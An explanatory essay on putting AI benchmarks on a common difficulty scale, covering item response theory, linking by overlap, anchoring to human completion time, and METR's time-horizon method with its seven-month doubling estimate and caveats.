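# Using human completion time and other task properties to measure how hard tasks are for AI

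## Two ways to put different AI tests on one scale

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence by giving AI systems sets of tasks, called benchmarks or task suites, and counting how many the systems complete. A suite may contain school mathematics problems, programming jobs or questions about pictures. Most suites are informative only for a short time, because nearly every system fails nearly every task at first and the best systems complete almost all of them a few years later. Researchers then write a harder suite. A long record of progress therefore spans suites with different tasks, and combining their results into a single trend requires a common scale of difficulty.

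One way to put different AI tests on one scale is to measure a property of each task that does not depend on AI. The leading candidate is human time, which is how long a skilled person takes, or would probably take, to complete the task. METR, a research non-profit, uses it in its time horizon, the human time of tasks that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task property is called an anchor when its units are used to measure AI ability in this way. The other way, linking by overlap, joins two test suites through AI systems that researchers tested on both, without using any property of the tasks. Both methods are based on item response theory, a body of statistics developed around school examinations and psychological tests.

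### Why scores on different suites do not compare

An AI system's score on a test suite is usually the share of tasks it completes, which depends on the tasks as much as on the system. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model from China that scored 79.8% on questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. We cannot predict from this score how likely the model is to solve a particular question, even if we know whether the question is easy or hard, and the score is a poor guide to performance on other mathematics benchmarks. Even within one suite, equal differences in score need not be equal differences in ability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who gets six questions out of ten right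 is not thereby 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four.

A single benchmark usually can't compare old and new AI systems, because it is too hard for the old ones or too easy for the new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each problem. OpenAI's first GPT and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's later systems o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, a set of common-sense questions about what a pronoun refers to, so their scores would not show the difference between them. Few benchmarks suit both ends of a long period because, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, they tend to saturate within one to three years. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services,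 found only ten benchmarks that met two fairly mild requirements: at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024, and enough spread among the newer systems' scores to tell those systems apart.

### Ability, difficulty and log-odds

Item response theory replaces the score with two quantities, the test-taker's ability and each task's difficulty, and links them to the log-odds of success. If p is the probability of success, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of 0. At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are 1.39, and at 20% the log-odds are −1.39. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, unlike probabilities, which must lie between 0% and 100%. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 80% to 94% is about as large as a rise from 50% to 80%, because each multiplies the odds by about four.

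The simplest model of this kind is due to the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. Writing A for the ability of a test-taker and D for the difficulty of a task, the Rasch model is

log-odds of success = A − D

or, solved for the probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(A − D)). Wilson and De Boeck, in *Descriptive and explanatory item response models*, a chapter from 2004, compare the test-taker to a hurdler and the tasks to hurdles of different heights. When ability equals the height of the hurdle, the hurdler clears it half the time. The further ability exceeds the height, the closer the chance comes to certainty.

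Researchers cannot observe A or D directly, so they estimate the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, using the answers of 5,000 language models to 1,319 school word problems to estimate one ability per model and one difficulty per problem. The Rasch formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so if one AI system's ability is one unit higher than another's, its log-odds of success are one unit higher on every task. The gap between the two systems therefore does not depend on which tasks the researchers chose, as long as the difficulties of all those tasks lie on one scale.

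Real tasks do not all behave so neatly. Some separate weak from strong test-takers sharply and others hardly at all. The two-parameter model, which goes back to Allan Birnbaum's work of 1968, therefore gives each task a slope S as well as a difficulty:

log-odds of success = S × (A − D)

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, on the scale of the organisation's capability index, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. An AI system at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150 the expected scores are 59% and 72%, so the order reverses. To go from 20% to 80%, a system needs about 35 more points of ability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. When slopes differ, then, one test may be harder for weak systems and the other harder for strong ones.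 Such reversals cannot occur in the Rasch model, because it uses a single slope.

In both models the scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each difference A − D, and so every predicted probability, unchanged. In the two-parameter model the unit is also arbitrary, because doubling all abilities and difficulties and halving all slopes gives the same predictions. The data can't determine the zero or the unit, so the analyst has to choose them. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI first fixes the average difficulty and average slope of its benchmarks, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic system from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

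A statement such as "this system has an ability of 145" thus means nothing until someone names the reference points. Differences between scores are more meaningful, because moving the zero doesn't change them and changing the unit doesn't change their ratios. Epoch AI's *FAQ* accordingly treats a step from 100 to 110 as equal, in theory, to a step from 140 to 150. That equality depends on the choice of the logistic formula, though, and the essay on the missing y-axis objects that the intervals of such an index come from modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ. Wilson and De Boeck's chapter can be used to support the same objection, because it also writes the Rasch model in a form where the odds of success equal one positive number for the test-taker divided by another for the task. The two forms give identical predictions, but equal steps in log-odds become equal ratios on the second scale.

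### Linking by overlap

Two suites with no tasks in common can be put on one scale if several AI systems were tested on both. Each suite alone gives a scale with an arbitrary zero, and the shared systems' results show how far apart the two zeros are. For example, if a system succeeds half the time on a typical task from the first suite and 20% of the time on a typical task from the second, the second suite is harder by 1.39 in log-odds. Adjusting for this difference puts every system tested on either suite on the same scale. Suites that share no systems can still be linked through a chain, in which old and intermediate systems are tested on one suite, and intermediate and new systems on another.

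The Epoch Capabilities Index is the largest scale of this kind for AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, fits the two-parameter formula to AI systems' average scores on whole benchmarks, since results on individual questions are often unavailable. Ho and colleagues, who developed the approach, used 1,324 scores of 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings, and dropped any system with scores on fewer than four benchmarks. The current index includes a system only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, the range where scores are most informative. Neither version uses release dates, so the method does not build in a steady rise over time. Because all the values are fitted together, a system's number can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds results for other systems.

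The method assumes that a system shared by two suites has the same ability on both. Ho and colleagues found exceptions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, than its overall ability predicted. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, several Claude systems did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini systems did better. Linking these two suites only through Claude systems would therefore make the programming suite look easier, relative to the image suite, than linking them only through Gemini systems. These differences partly cancel when suites share many systems from many developers, which is a reason to prefer extensive overlap to a few links.

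The same problem occurs in reverse in school testing, where it can be impossible to detect. *The Equivalence of LLTMs Depends on the Design* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) gives an example with two hypothetical groups of children who take the same three questions. The Rasch model holds within each group, and the difference in difficulty between questions 2 and 3 is the same in both, but question 1 is easier than question 2 in one group and harder in the other. An analyst can assume that questions 2 and 3 kept their difficulty and use them to link the groups, or assume that question 1 kept its difficulty and the other two shifted by the same amount. Both analyses fit the answers equally well but imply different gaps in ability between the groups, so the analyst needs other evidence about which questions kept their difficulty.

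### Anchoring, and a case in which overlap fails

An anchor is a property that people have measured for every task in both suites, so it connects the suites even if no AI system ever took both. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) calls the general idea capability anchoring and breaks it into three steps. The first step estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI system from the record of successes and failures. The second fits a curve that converts the measured property into difficulty; when the property is human time, this curve is the conversion function. The third uses the curve in reverse to find the human time at which the typical task has the difficulty that gives a particular system an even chance of success. That human time is the system's ability in the units of the anchor. Some methods, including METR's, merge the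 first two steps.

In an invented example, an old AI system attempted three short tasks many times each, and a new system did the same with three long ones. Neither system attempted the other's tasks.

| Human time of the task | Old system's success rate | New system's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 80% | not tested |
| 4 minutes | 50% | not tested |
| 16 minutes | 20% | not tested |
| 64 minutes | not tested | 80% |
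| 256 minutes (a little over 4 hours) | not tested | 50% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | not tested | 20% |

Both systems complete half of their attempts, so they look equal on raw scores. But the two tests have no overlap that could put them on one scale. Raising or lowering the new system's ability and the difficulties of all three long tasks by the same amount, however large, does not change the predicted success rates in the right-hand column. The results are therefore compatible with a new system that is far better than the old one, far worse, or exactly as good.

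Human completion time can link the two tests. In each column, when a task takes a person four times as long, the odds of success are four times smaller, so the log-odds fall by 1.39. We can therefore place all six tasks on one line, with difficulty rising by 1.39 for every fourfold increase in human time. The old system has an even chance of success at 4 minutes and the new one at 256 minutes. That is three fourfold increases, so the gap in ability is 3 × 1.39, or about 4.16. The new system should then complete a 4-minute task with odds of 64 to 1, or 98.5% of the time. Choosing another zero for the difficulty scale would shift the line and both abilities together, so the readings of 4 and 256 minutes would stay the same. In this respect, a scale anchored to human time is less arbitrary than one based on overlap.

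The calculation depends on an assumption with a weaker and a stronger part. The weaker part is that a single function converts human time into difficulty for AI in both suites, so that tasks with equal human time are about equally hard for AI, and that this difficulty never falls as human time grows. If that is right, the new system is at least as able as the old one. But it could be wrong if, for example, the long tasks take people hours only because they involve a lot of routine typing, which AI systems do easily. Then a 64-minute task from the long suite might be no harder for AI than a 1-minute task from the short one, and the two systems might be equally able.

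The stronger part concerns the stretch between 16 and 64 minutes, where the example contains no tasks. The calculation took the slope there to be the same as on either side. Other slopes fit the six results just as well and give other answers:

| Rise in difficulty between 16 and 64 minutes | Gap in ability (log-odds) | New system's predicted success on a 4-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39, as elsewhere | 4.16 | 98.5% |
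| none | 2.77 | 94.1% |
| 2.77, twice as steep | 5.55 | 99.6% |

In all three rows the systems reach a 50% chance of success at 4 and 256 minutes, so measuring ability in minutes gives the same 64-fold increase each time, although the underlying improvement is twice as large in the third row as in the second. Real suites usually have no such clean gap, but the same problem arises whenever researchers extend a suite to longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found a roughly straight line in METR's present data, but they see no reason in advance why new, longer tasks should follow it, and they think the curve could become unusually flat or steep.

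Running the old system on the long tasks would give limited information. Under the first row's assumption, it would complete a 256-minute task once in 65 attempts, so 20 attempts would yield no successes about 73% of the time. A string of failures would rule out the two systems being equal but would not distinguish a gap of 4 from a gap of 6. Testing a third system of intermediate ability on all six tasks would be far more informative, and sets of results often include such systems. Anchoring and overlap can then be used together, with shared systems used to estimate the shape of the conversion function wherever there are enough of them.

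Ho and colleagues see two advantages in their method: it assumes no relationship between a task's length and an AI system's success, and it can include almost any benchmark with a score. Nguyen and Fithian accept the second advantage but think it makes the index harder to interpret. Few people have any intuition for a gain of ten index points. A change from tasks of minutes to tasks of hours is easier to grasp, provided that human completion time tracks difficulty for AI well enough to serve as the scale.

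### Describing difficulty and explaining it

How well it does so is a statistical question, and psychologists had built models for it long before anyone tested AI systems in this way. In the Rasch model each task has its own difficulty, which the analyst estimates from the results and leaves without further comment. In 1973 the psychologist Gerhard Fischer proposed to compute difficulties from properties of the tasks instead. His linear logistic test model keeps the Rasch formula for the log-odds and adds a second equation:

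D = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + c

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are covariates, which are recorded properties of the task that may help predict its difficulty. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on are the same for all tasks, and c is a constant that accounts for the scale's arbitrary zero. For a test of addition, x₁ could be the number of additions in a problem and x₂ the number of carries. With weights of 0.4 and 1.1, a problem with two additions and one carry has a difficulty of 1.9 above the constant. Bechger and colleagues say the model's purpose is to test theories about why questions are hard. If carrying makes sums difficult, its weight should be large, and the equation should predict the difficulty of sums that no child has yet tried. The straight line in the invented example above is a linear logistic test model with one covariate, the logarithm of human time.

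Fischer's model is an explanatory item response model, a type in which covariates predict the difficulties, the abilities or both. Paul De Boeck and Mark Wilson named this family of models and gave it a general framework in a book they edited in 2004. In their chapter, Wilson and De Boeck classify models by whether they only describe differences between test-takers or also explain them by properties, and they do the same for tasks. The Rasch model only describes the differences in both cases. They call it excellent for measuring people but no help for understanding people's answers in terms of properties. Fischer's model explains differences between tasks but only describes those between test-takers. For AI, explaining differences between test-takers would mean predicting ability from facts such as a system's release date or the computing power used to train it. The time horizon method doesn't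 do this, and METR uses release dates only to plot the results.

Explaining question difficulty by the properties of the questions can make a model fit the data less well. In an example from their chapter, Wilson and De Boeck analysed how 316 people answered 24 questions about reacting to annoying situations with verbal aggression. With a separate difficulty for each question, the deviance, a measure of misfit for which lower is better, was 8,072. When a few properties of the questions had to account for all the difficulties, it rose above 8,200, a larger increase than the reduction in free parameters could justify. The properties explained much of the variation in difficulty, but not all of it, and Fischer's equation has no term for the rest.

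A later version of the model gives it one. It appears in the same book, where Janssen, Schepers and Peres (2004), in *Models with item and item group predictors*, treat the difficulty of a task as a prediction plus a residual:

D = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + c + residual

The residual is how much harder or easier a task is than expected from its covariates. Suppose two programming tasks each take a person an hour, and an AI system is expected to succeed at typical one-hour tasks half the time. It completes the first task in 80% of attempts and the second in 20%. If the first task is also easier for other AI systems by a similar margin, the first has a residual of −1.39 and the second +1.39. The first might resemble thousands of programs on the internet, while the second might depend on an obscure piece of software, but the residual doesn't identify the cause. It is a property of the task and applies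 to every system, unlike the luck that makes the same system succeed on one run and fail on the next.

The model treats the residuals as draws from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's width from the data. That width is the most direct measure of how good an anchor is. A width of zero gives Fischer's original model, in which human time would fully determine difficulty. In the units of the invented example, a standard deviation of 1.39 would mean that about one task in three is as hard for AI as a typical task at least four times as long, or as easy as one at most a quarter as long. An anchor with residuals that wide can still place AI systems on a scale, because each system attempts many tasks and the residuals tend to average out, but it is much worse at predicting whether a system will complete any one task.

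## METR's time horizon: from human time to a measure of AI ability

METR's original method equates a task's difficulty with the logarithm of its human time, with no other covariates and no residual, so the analyst only has to estimate how each AI system's success falls as tasks get longer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 13 systems, from GPT-2 (2019) to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025). They timed people on 170 tasks, had the AI systems attempt the same tasks, fitted a success curve to each system's results, and found the human time at which each curve reaches 50%.

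### The case for human time

Human time was one of several candidate measures of difficulty. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview from September 2025, Daniel Filan suggested three others to Rein, a co-author. These were people's ratings of difficulty from 1 to 10, the years of education a task requires, and the share of people who succeed at it. Rein replied that METR had compared some measures but far from all. He expected ratings and success rates mainly to reflect how much expertise a task demands, which existing benchmarks already test. AI systems can solve olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can solve, yet still fail at ordinary jobs with many steps. Timing only people with the right expertise removes much of the difference in expertise between tasks, and Rein thinks what remains is closer to the number of actions a task requires.

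Filan objected that this can make easy and hard tasks look the same. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation if you know how, though the equation is in some sense harder. Rein answered that METR wants to leave expertise out. Human time may therefore be a poor measure of difficulty for tasks that are hard for AI because they require rare knowledge. Rein gave a possible example from METR's suite, in which the test-taker must find two inputs that produce the same output in a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm. He thought this task depended more on expertise than on a long series of actions.

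### The tasks and the attempts

The tasks come from three suites, which together cover human times from about a second to more than a day.

| Suite | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Choose which of four files most likely contains a password |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) |
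| RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) | 7 | 8 hours | Repair a language model with scrambled embeddings, the numbers that represent words |

METR already had HCAST and RE-Bench, and wrote SWAA for this paper. The shortest HCAST tasks take people about a minute, and systems from before 2023 fail everything longer than that, so METR needed shorter tasks to measure them. The team wrote 71 short tasks without looking at how AI systems did on them, then dropped the five that more than one baseliner had failed. Few tasks in the combined set take between 15 seconds and 4 minutes. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well they can measure horizons in that range, and success rates jump at the boundary between SWAA and HCAST. The invented example had the same weakness, with its gap between 16 and 64 minutes, but METR's situation is better because systems from GPT-4 onwards attempted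 tasks on both sides of the gap.

A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the baseliners who completed it. The geometric mean averages times on a logarithmic scale, so one very slow person affects it less than they would affect an ordinary average. METR's researchers estimated the times for 21 HCAST tasks, which adds error, and set the time for every RE-Bench task at eight hours.

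Each AI system attempted each task about eight times. For all but the shortest tasks, METR connected the system to a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands on a computer, see the results and decide what to do next. METR counted each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, it set the success threshold based on human performance. The threshold for RE-Bench, for example, is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. An attempt that falls just short of the threshold counts the same as one that makes no progress, which matters for the longest tasks. When Kwa and colleagues used the graded scores instead, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 59 minutes to nearly two hours. They think that figure is too generous, because an average score of 50% is easier to reach than the human-based threshold is to meet half the time.

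### A success curve for each system

Writing t for the human time of a task, the model for one AI system is

log-odds of success = β × (ln h − ln t)

where ln is the natural logarithm, and h and β are two numbers that the analyst estimates for that system. The same formula is simpler in terms of odds:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

When t equals h, the odds of success are 1 to 1, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. An ordinary logistic regression estimates h and β by finding the values that make the system's recorded successes and failures most probable.

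METR's model is the two-parameter item response model with two changes. First, the difficulty of each task, ln t, is known in advance instead of estimated, which puts ability, ln h, on the scale of human time. Second, the slope varies by AI system instead of by task, so METR needs 13 slopes instead of 170. METR can also fit each system separately, so adding a new system doesn't change the old horizons, unlike in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

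A drawback of the separate slopes is that the gap in log-odds between two systems depends on the task's human time, unlike in the Rasch model. A system with a steeper curve can be better than another on short tasks and worse on long ones, so which one ranks higher may depend on whether we compare 50% or 80% horizons.

### A worked example

Suppose two systems both have a 50% horizon, h, of 60 minutes, but one has a slope, β, of 1 and the other a slope of 0.5. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so each system's 80% horizon is the human time t, in minutes, at which (60 / t)^β equals 4.

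With a slope of 1, this gives 60 / t = 4, so t = 15 minutes. With a slope of 0.5, the square root of 60 / t must be 4, so 60 / t = 16 and t = 3.75 minutes. The shallower curve's 80% horizon is a quarter as long, although the 50% horizons are identical.

| Human time of the task | Success rate, slope 1 | Success rate, slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 89% |
| 3.75 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 67% |
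| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% |

Doubling the human time halves the odds of success when the slope is 1, but cuts them by only 29% when the slope is 0.5. With the shallower slope, a task therefore has to be much shorter before the odds reach 4 to 1, which is an 80% success rate. In general, the 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times the 80% horizon, where β is the slope. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of about 1. Across all the systems, the 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizons, which implies a slope of about 0.86.

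Because the curve has only two parameters, results at one end affect the fit at the other. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, warned in a January 2026 METR note that the 20%, 50% and 80% horizons are therefore not fully independent estimates. If the first system in the table improved on 16-hour tasks and did exactly as well as before on all shorter ones, the best-fitting curve would become flatter, and the 80% horizon could fall even though the system had not got worse at any task. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve in which the success rate still never rises with human time. METR has not used one, partly because the suite has too few tasks to support more parameters. The 80% horizon began as a check on the 50% horizon. Kwa recommends a flexible curve to anyone who wants to measure high success rates properly and has a large enough suite.

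Extending the curve to higher reliability gives nearly arbitrary results. At 99%, the odds are 99 to 1, so the first invented system would have a horizon of 36 seconds and the second 0.4 seconds, which is too short for a person to read the question. METR does not report 99% horizons. Kwa estimates that measuring them would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of human time. The share of broken tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were broken, no system could score above 98%, and the analysis would give every system a 99% horizon of zero.

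### Related tasks and the width of the intervals

Many tasks are variations on one another, such as HCAST's crossword tasks, which differ in the size of the grid. A system that can do one can often do the others, so counting them all equally would give crosswords too much influence. Kwa and colleagues therefore give each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. A family of nine then counts as much as three unrelated tasks, a compromise between nine (no adjustment) and one (equal weight for every family). The adjustment is large for SWAA, whose 66 tasks fall into only five families and together weigh at most as much as 18 unrelated tasks. The 97 HCAST tasks, in 46 families, weigh at least as much as 52. Kwa and colleagues also tried weighting all tasks equally and found that the trend hardly changed.

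Kwa and colleagues compute the uncertainty intervals with a bootstrap, which uses the existing data to estimate how much the results would vary if they had chosen other tasks. They draw task families at random with repetition, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They then draw tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way, and refit every curve to the new sample. They repeat this 10,000 times, and the 95% interval spans the middle 95% of the results. The human times stay fixed throughout, so the intervals don't account for errors in them.

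These intervals are wide. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa says in a METR note that he does not know whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The intervals for earlier systems usually extended by a factor of about two in each direction, and they have grown because the newest systems complete most of the suite. Comparisons between systems are somewhat more reliable than the individual figures, because a sample with easy tasks raises the horizons of all the systems together and barely affects the rate of growth. Still, a difference of 10% or 20% between two systems means little.

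### How the oldest systems got a horizon

GPT-2 could not attempt the longer tasks because it can process less text at a time than METR's scaffold needs. It could answer SWAA questions, which require only choosing an option or writing a few words. Kwa and colleagues gave it a score of zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task because the much more capable GPT-3 had scored zero on all of them. They report that leaving out these assumed zeros makes a negligible difference.

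The original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so METR tested davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI advertises as equivalent, and plotted their results at the originals' release dates. Some SWAA questions offer four options, so random guessing gets about a quarter of them right, but METR's curve falls towards zero. METR says this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and not by enough to matter.

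The early horizons are therefore rough. Kwa concedes that SWAA is of lower quality than some easy benchmarks from outside software, but argues that it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. If we drew the trend through only GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out six years later, the horizon would double about every 170 days starting from half a second and about every 215 days starting from three seconds. Including the systems in between narrows this gap, so Kwa's claim is reasonable for a trend of several months per doubling, but not for a comparison that depends on a few weeks.

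### How well human time predicted success

For each task, Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all the AI systems and compared the result with the logarithm of human time. Human time accounted for about 83% of the variation (R² = 0.83), a correlation of 0.91 in magnitude. This is stronger than the average correlation between the success rates of two AI systems, which was 0.73, but the comparison slightly favors human time because an average over many systems contains less noise than the results of any one of them. The correlation is also high because human times in the suite span a factor of roughly 10,000, and even a crude measure would separate questions that take seconds from projects that take a day. Among tasks of similar length, human time is a much weaker guide to AI success rates.

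For each system and task, METR calculated the excess success rate, which is the observed rate minus the rate predicted from human time, divided by the predicted rate. If human time captured everything that makes a task hard, different systems' excess rates would be uncorrelated. Their average correlation was 0.40, so tasks evidently have residuals that METR's formula leaves out, meaning that some tend to be harder or easier across systems than human time predicts.

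Kwa and colleagues tested one other predictor at length, which they called messiness. Two contractors and a researcher checked every HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 features that are common in real work and likely to trouble AI systems, such as a changing environment, a limited resource, unclear scoring, and no way to check an answer while working. Tasks had an average of 3.2 of these features, and none had more than eight. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Among tasks that take humans the same time, the average success rate was about 8 percentage points lower for each additional feature. Success rates on messier and cleaner tasks rose at a similar pace over time, with no sign that progress on messy work was levelling off.

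Messiness therefore adds information that human time lacks, but it would be a poor anchor. People disagree about which tasks are messy. Rein told Filan that one of his colleagues would not call any of METR's tasks messy, because a computer can score them all. METR also chose the features partly because it expected AI systems of the time to struggle with them, so the ratings may work less well for systems released much earlier or later.

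A small experiment in the same paper shows that a change to a task can make it harder for people and easier for AI. The original task was to answer a question about the "AR report", one of many files in a set of folders. In the altered version, METR gave the files and folders meaningless names and told the test-taker only that the answer was in one of them. Baseliners took 53 minutes instead of 24. With a slope of 1, METR's formula would predict that the success rate of OpenAI's o1 would fall from 34% to about 19%. It rose to 50% instead, though the experiment had only about a hundred attempts in total. In the original version, o1 often searched for the phrase "AR report", found nothing because the file's name was "ARA report", and guessed. Without that phrase, it searched more widely.

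### The seven-month doubling time

Kwa and colleagues measured progress by plotting each system's 50% horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The line explained at least 96% of the variation among the 11 leading systems, while linear and hyperbolic growth fitted poorly. The 80% horizon doubled every 213 days, so the choice of success rate changed the length of the horizons but barely affected how fast they grew.

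The estimated pace depended on the period. METR had started with systems from 2023 and 2024, using only HCAST and RE-Bench. Adding Claude 3.7 Sonnet to this smaller dataset gave a doubling time of 191 days, close to the figure for the whole period. This is a useful check because the smaller dataset excludes SWAA and the oldest systems. With only systems from 2024, however, the horizon doubled about every three months. METR wrote that growth might have sped up in 2024 but that it could not clearly distinguish this from noise. The conference version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, added OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes, and kept the estimated doubling time of seven months.

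The seven-month doubling time is the 2025 estimate for the whole period since 2019, and later estimates have replaced it as a description of recent progress. In September 2025 Rein told Filan that a four-month doubling time had predicted new systems since 2024 much better, although he had little confidence in lines fitted to 10 or 15 points. In January 2026 METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems on a suite with more long tasks.

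The doubling time matters more for forecasts than the horizon of any one system. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and uses a doubling time of 218 days. Reaching a horizon of one working month (167 hours) would take about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, it would take only one more doubling, or 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years. Kwa therefore regards the slope of the trend as the paper's main result and attaches little importance to the exact horizon of any system.

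### What a time horizon means

The graph of horizons against release dates became well known, and METR's staff have tried to correct how people read it. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, one of the authors, as saying that people were reading too much into it in several ways.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not to how long an AI system can work on its own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less. A system that works for a long time does not necessarily have a long horizon. Solving 1,000 mathematics problems of one hour each is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people or many copies of an AI system could share the work. A long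 task in METR's sense is hard to divide, such as debugging a complex program in which each repair reveals a new problem. Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a system can replace with a 50% success rate.

The horizon is also not the longest task a system can complete, although the short description in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* defines it that way before giving the correct method. In the worked example, both systems have a one-hour horizon, but they complete some 16-hour tasks and fail some one-minute tasks.

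The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, and a system's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Success therefore depends largely on which task the system gets, and repeating a failed attempt often won't help.

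Human time here means the time needed by a capable outsider, such as a new employee or a freelancer, who knows the field but not the project. People who already know the project may need much less time for the same work. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. A two-hour horizon on these tasks does not imply a two-hour horizon in other work, and horizons can differ between kinds of task by orders of magnitude, as both Kwa and Epoch AI point out.

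An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that people can hand over a day's work. In his METR note, Kwa observes that some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, because errors are damaging or hard to detect. He also expects that doubling the horizon will not double the share of work that AI can do. A system with a longer horizon may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. To work out how much time a system saves, researchers would need to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the results and doing the remaining work themselves, none of which is included in METR's success rates.

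## How long the tasks take people, and what errors in those times do

METR fits its success curve as if each task's human time were exact, though that time usually comes from a few people's attempts and sometimes from a guess. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. If the factor varies with task length, the doubling time changes too.

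### How METR times a task

METR's baseliners for HCAST, the suite with most of the longer tasks, are contractors with backgrounds in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes how they work in the same computing environment as the AI systems and try to reach a target score. METR records their screens and audio and checks the recordings for cheating, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. Baseliners earn an hourly rate for up to eight hours per task, a bonus if they succeed, and another if they beat everyone else's time.

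Baseliners made about 460 attempts at the 97 HCAST tasks, nearly five per task. METR kept the 286 successful ones, about three per task, and took the geometric mean of the times for each task. METR chose the geometric mean because it predicted AI success better than the ordinary average did. According to Kwa's METR note, the ordinary average would make the times about 25% longer.

METR timed the other two suites differently. Its own staff answered the SWAA questions on a web page that started timing after the general instructions and stopped when they answered. The usual setup would have added seconds or tens of seconds, more than many of these questions take. Baseliners on RE-Bench had eight hours to get the best score they could. They were allowed to use AI tools, so the success threshold METR derived from their scores may be too high.

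METR also watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how baseliners spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer often took between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Baseliners also spent more than a quarter of their time looking up things they had once known, such as how to forward a network port. AI systems do both almost instantly, so some of the variation in human time on short tasks probably has little to do with difficulty for AI. This may be one reason Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as human time goes from 2 to 30 minutes.

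### Tasks that nobody has timed

For tasks with no successful timed attempt, METR uses an expert's estimate of the human time. In the original suite, these estimates drew on test runs that did not follow the baselining rules and on the times of similar tasks. In the larger suite of 228 tasks that METR has used since January 2026, 29% of the human times are estimates. The share is much higher among the longest tasks, where METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

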